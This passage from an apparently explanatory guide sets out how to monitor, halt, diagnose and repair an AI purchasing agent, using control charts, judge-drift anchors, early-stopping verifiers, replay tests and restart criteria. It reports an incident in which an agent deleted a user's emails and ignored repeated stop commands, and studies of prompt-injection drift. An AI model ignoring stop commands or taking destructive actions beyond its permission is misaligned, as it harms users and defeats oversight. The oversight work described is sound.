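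An e-process can stay valid when results arrive late. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves this for one such monitor, provided the software processes results in the order they arrive and the delay is unrelated to the outcome. In contract work, the delay does depend on the outcome, because staff may find an error after two days, whereas an action counts as correct only at the end of the 30-day correction period. If the software counted errors immediately, its first results would all be errors and it would raise a false alarm. Every action should therefore enter the chart exactly 30 days after it ran. The alarm for a rise to 5% then comes about 37 calendar days after the change.

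Missing corrections are worse than late ones, because waiting doesn't help. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes results that are late from those whose absence depends on the system's decision or on the result itself. Late results make an estimate out of date, while missing results of this kind make it biased. Suppose staff normally correct every error, but in December they are busy and correct only half. If the agent's error rate doubles from 2% to 4% that month, the correction rate stays at 2%, and no rule based on corrections can detect the change.

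A random audit avoids both problems. If an employee checks ten randomly chosen actions a day against the signed contracts, a CUSUM on the audit results needs, on average, the same 206 actions to detect a rise from 2% to 5%. That takes 21 working days, or about 29 calendar days, which is still sooner than waiting for the corrections. The audit needs its own baseline because a careful check finds errors that staff would normally miss.

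### Whether the agent or the judge has changed

A judge can score every action within seconds, so an operator may prefer to monitor the judge's scores instead of waiting for corrections. But the judge can also change, so if its scores fall, either the agent has got worse or the judge has become stricter.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tests a way to tell these apart. Before monitoring starts, people label a fixed set of items, called anchors. During monitoring, the software regularly picks an anchor at random and has the current judge score it again. The anchors and their human labels never change, so any shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels must come from the judge.

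Two sets of e-processes run side by side. The main one uses the judge's scores on new items to look for a decline in the system, and the other looks for a change in the anchor gap. After each anchor, the software multiplies the evidence by:

`1 + λ × (baseline gap − current gap)`

Before this step, the software converts the gaps to a scale from 0 to 1. It chooses λ, the size of the bet, using only earlier anchors. A second e-process reverses the sign, so that the method detects both stricter and more lenient judges. The verdict depends on which alarm comes first, with a margin called the guard window:

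| Alarms | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Neither | No drift |
| Anchor alarm before the main alarm, within the guard window after it, or alone | The judge changed |
| Main alarm, and no anchor alarm by the end of the guard window | The system changed |

Li used two sets of existing human ratings, one of chatbot replies and one of summaries. Each condition had 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items, with any change starting at item 300. The judge scored one of 200 anchors after every five items. In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash silently replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. In another, the model stayed the same but received a stricter prompt.

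| | Chatbot replies | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| New judge model detected and identified | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt identified, with a guard window of 300 items | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| False alarms on unchanged streams: anchor method | 3% | 3% |
| False alarms on unchanged streams: rolling significance test | 75% | 67% |

The rolling test, which Li describes as standard industry practice, was run at the 5% level after every anchor. On the chatbot replies, 16 of its 60 alarms came before the judge had changed. A classical detector related to CUSUM, with a threshold calibrated on unchanged streams, raised few false alarms but detected the switch to the new judge model in only 8% of streams of chatbot replies.

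The perfect score for the new model came from an easier test. The new judge was more lenient and the main monitor alarms only when scores fall, so there was hardly any risk of blaming the system. The stricter prompt is the better test because it did lower the main scores. In half of those 120 runs, the system had also got worse, but "judge" still counts as the correct verdict because nobody can trust the main alarm until someone has dealt with the judge.

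The number of anchors was decisive. With 50 anchors and one check every 20 items, the main alarm came first, and the method wrongly attributed 48 of 60 simulated changes in the judge to the system. A longer guard window helps, but it delays the diagnosis when the system is the cause.

**Pooled monitoring.** In another experiment, quality fell on only one topic and one criterion. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline, even when the strong judge scored 30% of the items. At the same sampling rate, a monitor with a separate e-process for each topic and criterion detected it in 72% of streams. This is a further reason to split the purchasing agent's figures by type of action. If only price adjustments get worse, with errors rising from 2% to 20%, a CUSUM that tracks only those adjustments raises an alarm after about 27 of them, or seven working days. A CUSUM that tracks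 all actions takes about ten days.

A separate chart is slow to show small changes. At four price adjustments a day, detecting a rise from 2% to 5% in that group takes about 52 working days.

Li's tests did not cover contracts. The judges gave graded scores to short texts, while a contract judge has to compare an action with clauses, amendments and delivery records, and often answers yes or no. The streams also contained far more items than a purchasing agent produces in the same time. On the chatbot replies, detecting the new judge model took a median of 498 items, which would be more than 12 days of the purchasing agent's work. However, only about 100 of those items were anchor checks, which don't depend on new actions, so the company could run that many every night.

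The anchors should include cases on both sides of difficult decisions, such as late deliveries that do and don't justify ending a contract. Li pooled the anchors across topics, so a judge that becomes more lenient only about termination notices might go unnoticed. Anchors can also become outdated. If a court decision changes what counts as a material breach, the old labels are wrong, and the method will report drift in a judge that has correctly adapted.

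An unchanged judge can also agree less with people when it is given new kinds of cases. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this judge drift too, but fixed anchors can't reveal it, so people have to label recent cases. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a deployed judge whose operators do this every week with about 300 items, some accepted by the judge and some rejected. The judge stayed within the range of human disagreement throughout a large trial, but reviewers kept finding problems that the agreement score didn't show and that required changes to the scoring rules. For a purchasing agent that takes only 200 binding actions a week, labelling 20 or 30 of them would still reveal new kinds of cases.

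### Fixed and adaptive baselines

The company may change the agent's behaviour on purpose, for example by telling it to ask for a better price at every renewal instead of six in ten. A chart that compares the agent with the original baseline will then keep raising alarms, although the agent is doing what the company wants. An adaptive baseline, which the software recalculates from recent data, avoids these repeated alarms but creates a different problem.

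In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents that asked one another questions. The correct answers to ten of the 50 questions changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning. Agents that didn't replace old answers fell to about 20% accuracy on these ten questions. A Shewhart chart with fixed limits repeatedly flagged the useful learning as a fault. A chart with limits based on the last 200 steps raised few alarms.

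But an adaptive baseline can also absorb a harmful change that happens slowly enough. Helm and colleagues prove this for their type of chart under simplifying assumptions. They suspect that no monitor can ignore all legitimate learning and still catch every harmful change. CUSUM has the same weakness if its baseline comes from recent data.

Even a sudden change eventually disappears from an adaptive chart, because the new behaviour becomes the baseline once all the recent data come from after the change. If the purchasing company uses a 12-week window and ignores an alarm in March, the chart will look normal again by June, even though the agent is still making more errors. An alarm should therefore stay open until an employee closes it.

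The company can keep both baselines and compare them:

| Alarm | Likely explanation in the supplier example |
|---|---|
| Fixed baseline only | A gradual change, or an earlier one that nobody dealt with or recorded as accepted |
| Adaptive baseline only | A recent change that is still within the originally accepted range, such as the loss of an earlier improvement |
| Both | A recent change that takes the agent outside the accepted range |

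The software may update the adaptive baseline automatically, but only a named employee should replace the fixed one, after checking a sample of the agent's actions. The company should also keep the first baseline and compare the agent with it every few months. Otherwise a series of small, separately approved updates could add up to a change that nobody would have approved in one step. There is no reason to adapt limits that come from a contract, such as the 3% cap.

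Two charts raise more false alarms than one, and the company may still miss some slow changes with two baselines. Helm and colleagues suggest running different kinds of chart together, but they didn't test how much this helps.

### Stop a single run early

The rules so far detect changes over days or weeks, but a related method can stop a single run that is going wrong. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) starts with a verifier, a model that scores the agent's progress after each step. A simple rule such as "stop if the score falls below 0.2" has the same problem as a daily significance test, because a long run gives it many chances to raise a false alarm.

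E-valuator works in three stages:

1. The operator collects past runs with their scores and final results.
2. From some of these runs, software learns to estimate after each step how much more typical the scores so far are of a failed run than of a successful one.
3. From other runs that succeeded, the software records the highest value of this ratio in each run. It then sets a threshold that only a chosen share of successful runs would exceed.

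During a new run, the software stops the agent as soon as the ratio exceeds the threshold. The limit on false alarms applies to the whole run, however many steps it takes. This limit holds with high probability if future runs resemble those used for calibration.

The method kept false alarms below the chosen limit on all six sets of mathematics and question-answering tasks in the researchers' tests. On one set, with a limit of 40%, it caught 78% of failing runs and wrongly stopped 31% of successful ones. Using the verifier's raw scores caught 84% of failing runs but wrongly stopped 60% of successful ones. On a set of mathematics problems, stopping early cut the text the model generated by 16%, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49% because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

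A limit of 40% would be too high to be useful for the purchasing agent. If each action is one run, about 39 runs a day succeed, and stopping 31% of them would interrupt 12 correct actions a day. A 5% limit would allow about two such interruptions. With the researchers' settings, setting the threshold for that limit requires at least 116 successful runs, which the agent completes in three days. Collecting 100 failed runs to train the estimate would take 125 working days at 0.8 errors a day. Planted errors could shorten this, but only if they resemble real ones.

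A simpler rule than E-valuator may be enough. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared E-valuator with a single score threshold, calibrated so that the limit on false alarms also covers the whole run. On mathematics problems, E-valuator caught somewhat more failing runs in some settings, but the simple threshold raised its alarms earlier, after about half of the run. The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of rule. The monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs on one dataset, using a verifier trained for the task, but fewer than 80% on another, using a general-purpose verifier.

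An early alarm helps only if it comes before the binding action. In one of the mathematics tests, E-valuator took an average of 5.5 steps to stop a failing run. A purchasing agent might need only four steps to read a contract, calculate a deadline, draft a notice and send it. The software should therefore hold every binding call until the verifier has scored the steps leading up to it.

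## Stop, find the cause and repair the affected contracts

Suppose the CUSUM on staff corrections reaches 4 on Thursday, 21 January 2027. The alarm may be false, or the agent may have been making extra mistakes for days. The company has to limit the damage before it knows which is true, and the notice for contract 117 should go out the next day.

### Three levels of stop

| Level | What the agent can still do | Suitable for |
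|---|---|---|
| Approval for everything | Propose any action, which runs once an employee approves it | A statistical alarm with no serious error found so far |
| Drafts only | Read records and write drafts, while staff send notices and make payments themselves | Wrong notices or payments that have already gone out |
| Full halt | Nothing | Signs of prompt injection, destructive actions or tampering with the log |

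The operator can also apply a level to one type of action. If most of the corrections concerned price adjustments, requiring approval for those alone means four decisions a day instead of 40.

A full halt has to work from outside the agent, because the agent may ignore a message telling it to stop. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), an OpenClaw agent started deleting the emails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, although she had told it to ask first. According to Yue, the agent had lost that instruction when its software shortened the context. It ignored repeated commands to stop, and she had to end the program on the computer that hosted it. For the purchasing agent, the halt should revoke its credentials and make the gate reject all its calls.

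Delay also gives an agent time to build on its mistakes, as an engineer points out in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). To avoid that delay, an alarm can automatically switch the agent to approval mode, and an employee can then decide whether to restrict it further.

### The harm of stopping too much

The notice for contract 117 is already in the queue of delayed actions. If a full halt freezes the queue and the investigation lasts until 1 February, the notice misses its deadline and the contract renews. If the renewal requires purchases of 5,000 euros a month for a year, the halt commits the company to spending 60,000 euros. By comparison, an agent with a 5% error rate makes about two mistakes a day, and staff can correct most of them.

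Other contracts have deadlines too. With 1,200 contracts and one notice deadline a year for each, about 23 fall in an average week. A company that can't do this work without the agent can't afford to stop it, so it needs a manual fallback:

- a list of deadlines for the next 60 days, which ordinary software produces from the contract database every day
- a named employee for each type of action, with their own access to the bank and the mail system
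- templates for notices, and suppliers' current addresses
- a rule that someone reviews every waiting action on the day of a halt, and cancels it or sends it by hand

Staff should practise working without the agent for a day now and then. Otherwise they may discover during a real halt that only the agent's account can open the supplier's ordering website.

### Replay cases with one thing changed

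If the alarm came from a judge's scores, the operator first has to rule out a change in the judge. Staff should also read the corrections themselves, since eleven errors with the same wrong index figure don't need a statistical investigation. If the cause is still unclear, replaying old cases can narrow it down:

1. Choose 20 cases of the type that went wrong, and restore the records as they stood at the time. Use simulated suppliers.
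2. Run each case ten times with the current agent.
3. Put back the old model, leave everything else as it is, and run all the cases again. Do the same for the prompt, the tools and the memory, one at a time.
4. Run the cases with everything old.

The second step matters because some failures disappear on their own. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, restored failed runs of back-office agents to an earlier step and let the agents continue. Although they had selected failures that the agents repeated in most attempts, 27.7% of replays from a random step succeeded with nothing changed. An operator who replays a failed case with the old prompt and sees it succeed could easily credit the prompt for a chance success. The fair comparison is between runs with the old prompt and fresh runs with the current one.

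For price adjustments, the numbers of failures in 200 runs might show one of these invented patterns:

| Current agent | Old model | Old prompt | Old tools | Old memory | All old | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 39 | 42 | 5 | 38 | 4 | The new tools cause the errors |
| 40 | 5 | 4 | 41 | 39 | 4 | The new model and new prompt fail only in combination |
| 40 | 22 | 21 | 39 | 41 | 4 | The new model and new prompt each cause some of the errors |
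| 40 | 41 | 38 | 39 | 40 | 39 | The cause is in the records, the cases or something the company can't put back |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | The replay doesn't reproduce the fault, or the alarm was false |

With one run per case, the first pattern would show about four failures for the current agent and perhaps one with the old tools, a difference too small to rely on. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) likewise compares the spread of outcomes over repeated runs when it changes a step. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, the company can still test the other three parts, but it can identify the model as the cause only by ruling them out.

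The fourth pattern often means that the agent was working from bad information. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon attributed one incident in its shop to an engineer who followed advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Reverting to an older model would not have corrected the wiki.

A change that removes the errors doesn't necessarily correct their original cause. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40. Correcting either step can make the run succeed. Similarly, a stricter price gate might stop every wrong price while the purchasing agent continues to skip the cap clause. The next contract may have a term that the gate doesn't check.

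Another model can help with the diagnosis. Canale and Soulis asked 13 models to find the decisive mistake in each of 62 failed runs and correct it with a single action. The best, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points more than an unchanged replay did, though the differences between the 13 models could all be due to chance. All 13 models failed to repair the same five runs. The company should therefore test a model's diagnosis by replaying the run with the correction, even if the diagnosis sounds convincing.

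### Date the onset

The simplest estimate of when the errors increased is the last time the CUSUM was at zero, because the evidence that triggered the alarm built up from there. If that was five working days before the alarm, the agent has taken 200 actions since then, and staff have corrected 11 of them.

The estimate depends on how well the chart's design fits the real change. Emura and Ho (2016), in *A decision theoretic approach to change point estimation*, simulated batches of 50 items with a defect rate of 10% and a CUSUM designed for a rise to 13%. The rate always rose after batch 100:

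| Real defect rate after the change | Average alarm | Average last zero |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | Batch 122 | Batch 116 |
| 13% | Batch 107 | Batch 101 |
| 20% | Batch 102 | Batch 98 |

After a small change, the score often falls back to zero before it rises for good, so the last zero comes after the change. A large change raises the score at once, and because the score may already be above zero by chance, the last zero tends to come before the change.

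A single estimate can be far off even if the estimates are right on average. *Bias of estimator of change point detected by a CUSUM procedure* (Wu, 2004) reports average errors of about 3 to 12 observations, depending on the size of the change, in simulations where the change matched the chart's design. The error is much larger for the purchasing agent because corrections are rare. If the rate rises from exactly 2% to 5% and actions are independent, the last zero will be off by roughly 100 actions on average. It will come after the true onset in about two cases out of three, so a check that starts there will miss some affected actions. Starting 200 actions earlier would include the true onset about nine times in ten.

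Emura and Ho combine the last zero with a second estimate, the date that makes the observed data most probable. In data from a jewellery factory, the two methods gave batches 43 and 50, and the combination gave 49, with a 95% interval from 41 to 53. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (Saha and Ramdas, 2025) offers a method that works with any alarm rule. The method tests every possible date and keeps those consistent with the data. This set contains the true onset with the chosen probability, but only if the alarm came after a real change. Saha and Ramdas prove that no set of past dates can guarantee this without that condition if the chart eventually raises a false alarm, as CUSUM does.

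The log may give a more precise date. If it records a new tool version six days before the alarm, and the replay shows that the tools caused the drift, the check should start with the first action that used that version.

If a chart waits 30 days for corrections, then by the time the alarm goes off the agent will have taken about 860 further actions that the chart hasn't counted. Staff have to check those as well as the 200.

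### Three overlapping faults in Claude Code

Anthropic has published enough about a decline in its own coding agent to test this procedure on a real case. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes in 2026:

| Introduced | Change | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Lower default reasoning effort | 7 April |
| 26 March | A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour | 10 April |
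| 16 April | A prompt instruction to keep answers short | 20 April |

A single onset date would have been misleading because two faults were active from 26 March to 7 April. Undoing either one alone would have removed only some of the errors, as in the third pattern above.

The second fault appeared only after a long pause, so replaying ordinary cases would have missed it. Anthropic's engineers also had trouble reproducing it because an unrelated display change suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when they tested the public version. They needed more than a week to find the cause. The purchasing company should therefore replay cases with the same pauses, settings and software as the live agent.

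Changing one thing at a time did work for the third fault. Several weeks of tests before the release had shown no harm from the new instruction. The engineers later removed lines of the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. On a set of 60 test contracts, that drop is about two contracts. With the variation assumed for the purchasing agent, detecting it would take about 12 test rounds before the change and 12 after.

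Complaints may not rise until long after a fault begins. In an earlier case, described in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a routing fault began on 5 August 2025 and at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model. On 29 August, a routine change in how servers shared the load made it much worse, and complaints rose sharply. Anyone who dated the fault from that rise would have been 24 days late. Anthropic also reversed a change to that model although it couldn't reproduce the suspected bug there. A purchasing company can also reverse a change on incomplete evidence when doing so is easy.

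### Sort the affected actions and repair them

Staff should start with the actions they can still stop:

| State | Example | Repair | What to tell the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsent | A notice in the queue with the wrong end date | Cancel it, correct the record and send the right notice by hand before the deadline | Nothing |
| Sent but open | An order for 1,000 units instead of 100, which the supplier hasn't accepted | Withdraw it and send a corrected order | The number of the withdrawn order, the correct quantity and a request for confirmation, the same day |
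| Performed | A paid invoice for 3,000 units at 10.50 euros instead of 10.30 | Claim a credit of 600 euros and correct the price for future orders | The invoice, the clause that sets the cap, the amount and a named contact |

Within each group, the next deadline should determine the order. Compensating for an act already performed may require the supplier's consent, and an employee should ask a lawyer before calling a disputed notice a mistake. Writing quickly is still worthwhile because some legal relief depends on prompt notice.

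The list of 200 actions doesn't include what the agent failed to do. Staff also have to check the deadlines and renewals that fell on those days against the log, to find notices the agent never sent and discounts it never requested.

If the agent saved a wrong notice period, later actions may have relied on it, including some that were otherwise correct. Ding and colleagues recommend linking every outside effect to the records that justified it, so that one bad record leads to a limited list of effects to repair. The log entry for contract 117 names the version of the contract that the gate used, so staff can search for every action based on the faulty version, including any outside the 200.

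Employees should finish these repairs before the agent resumes. Clearing its memory leaves every wrong price in the database, where the agent will read it again. The title of *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) describes the same danger. An agent restored to an earlier state may also repeat an action that has already taken effect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that the agent may phrase the request slightly differently, so that the receiving system treats it as new. The agent may even reuse an approval. The company must therefore mark each repaired action as closed and record which approvals have been used, in a place that the restore doesn't affect.

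### Walk back through a single run

Software can do part of this search within one run. El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, use "drift" for the moment when an agent loses sight of its task during a run, for example because of a prompt injection. Their system starts at a suspected step and works backwards, using one small language model in five roles:

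1. It decides whether the step fits the task.
2. If not, it lists the writes that succeeded, meaning changes to outside systems, and any reads that had nothing to do with the task.
3. It names the applications involved, so that software can fetch their documentation.
4. It sorts the writes into those that the agent could reverse and those that it couldn't.
5. Once several steps in a row fit the task, it either returns the agent to the step before the drift or sends a report to a person.

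The researchers tested it on 40 tasks from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email and payments. They distracted the agent by inserting an instruction to do something else. In one test the distraction was temporary. In the other, its source stayed in place, like a malicious email that the agent will read again, so the system also had to warn the restarted agent.

| Distraction and agent | Success without drift | Drift without recovery | Recovery by the small model | Recovery by the agent's own model |
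|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary, GPT-4o | 35.3% | 0% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| Persistent, GPT-4o | 42.5% | 0% | 35.0% | 45.0% |
| Persistent, GPT-4o mini | 20.0% | 0% | 7.5% | 12.5% |

The small model, Granite 3.3 2B, recovered nothing until the researchers had trained it for the five roles. Both agents are old, and the results are rough because GPT-4o's success rate without drift differs by seven points between the two tests.

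For contract work, the main limitation is that these tests covered only drift without writes. If the agent has changed anything outside, the system passes the case to a person and doesn't yet reverse the change itself. Nearly every harmful run of the purchasing agent includes a write, so staff would get a report and a list but no automatic repair. Training also did little for Granite in the fourth role, where its average score from a judge model rose only from 0.72 to 0.78 out of 1.

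The system also needs another detector to supply the suspected step. The published algorithm only moves backwards from that step, so it would not list writes made later in the run. An operator who wants a complete list should start at the agent's last step. The researchers assume that an agent never returns to its task once it has started to drift. If the agent does return for a few steps, the algorithm can stop too soon and miss earlier writes.

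### Conditions for restarting

After a halt, the agent can return to normal work in stages, first only writing drafts and then acting with approval for every action. Before it acts without approval again, the company should repair the affected actions and remove any bad notes, records or supplier messages that could trigger the same fault. The corrected agent should also pass a replay of the cases that failed.

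Staff then check its new actions against the signed contracts. If they find no faults in 300 actions, the 95% upper bound on the fault rate is about 1%:

`1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01`

If the agent still made the fault in 1% of actions, 300 clean actions in a row would happen only about 5% of the time. At 40 actions a day, 300 actions take 7.5 working days. If the people checking catch only 80% of faults, the upper bound on the fault rate rises from 1% to about 1.25%.

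This condition should apply only to the fault that led to the alarm. An agent with the accepted error rate of 2% has a 0.2% chance of completing 300 actions without an error, so a ban on all errors would keep an acceptable agent stopped. For errors in general, the company could allow up to nine in 300 actions. An agent with a 2% error rate would pass that test 92% of the time, and one with a 5% error rate would pass 6.5% of the time.

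The 300 actions also have to resemble the ones that failed. If the fault affected price adjustments, 300 correct orders don't show whether it is gone. A normal mix of 300 actions contains only about 30 price adjustments, and 30 without a fault give an upper bound of 9.5% on the fault rate. Collecting 300 live price adjustments would take 75 working days. The company can test sooner by replaying old ones, provided they come from many different contracts. For a fault like the second one in Claude Code, the replayed cases would also have to include the long pause that triggered it.

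Until it has enough evidence, the company can let the agent place orders by itself but still require approval for price adjustments. Anthropic took a similar approach after its 2026 faults. It now runs broader tests on every prompt change and gradually introduces changes that might make its agent less capable, with a waiting period. When the purchasing agent resumes, the company resets the CUSUM to zero but keeps the same fixed baseline.
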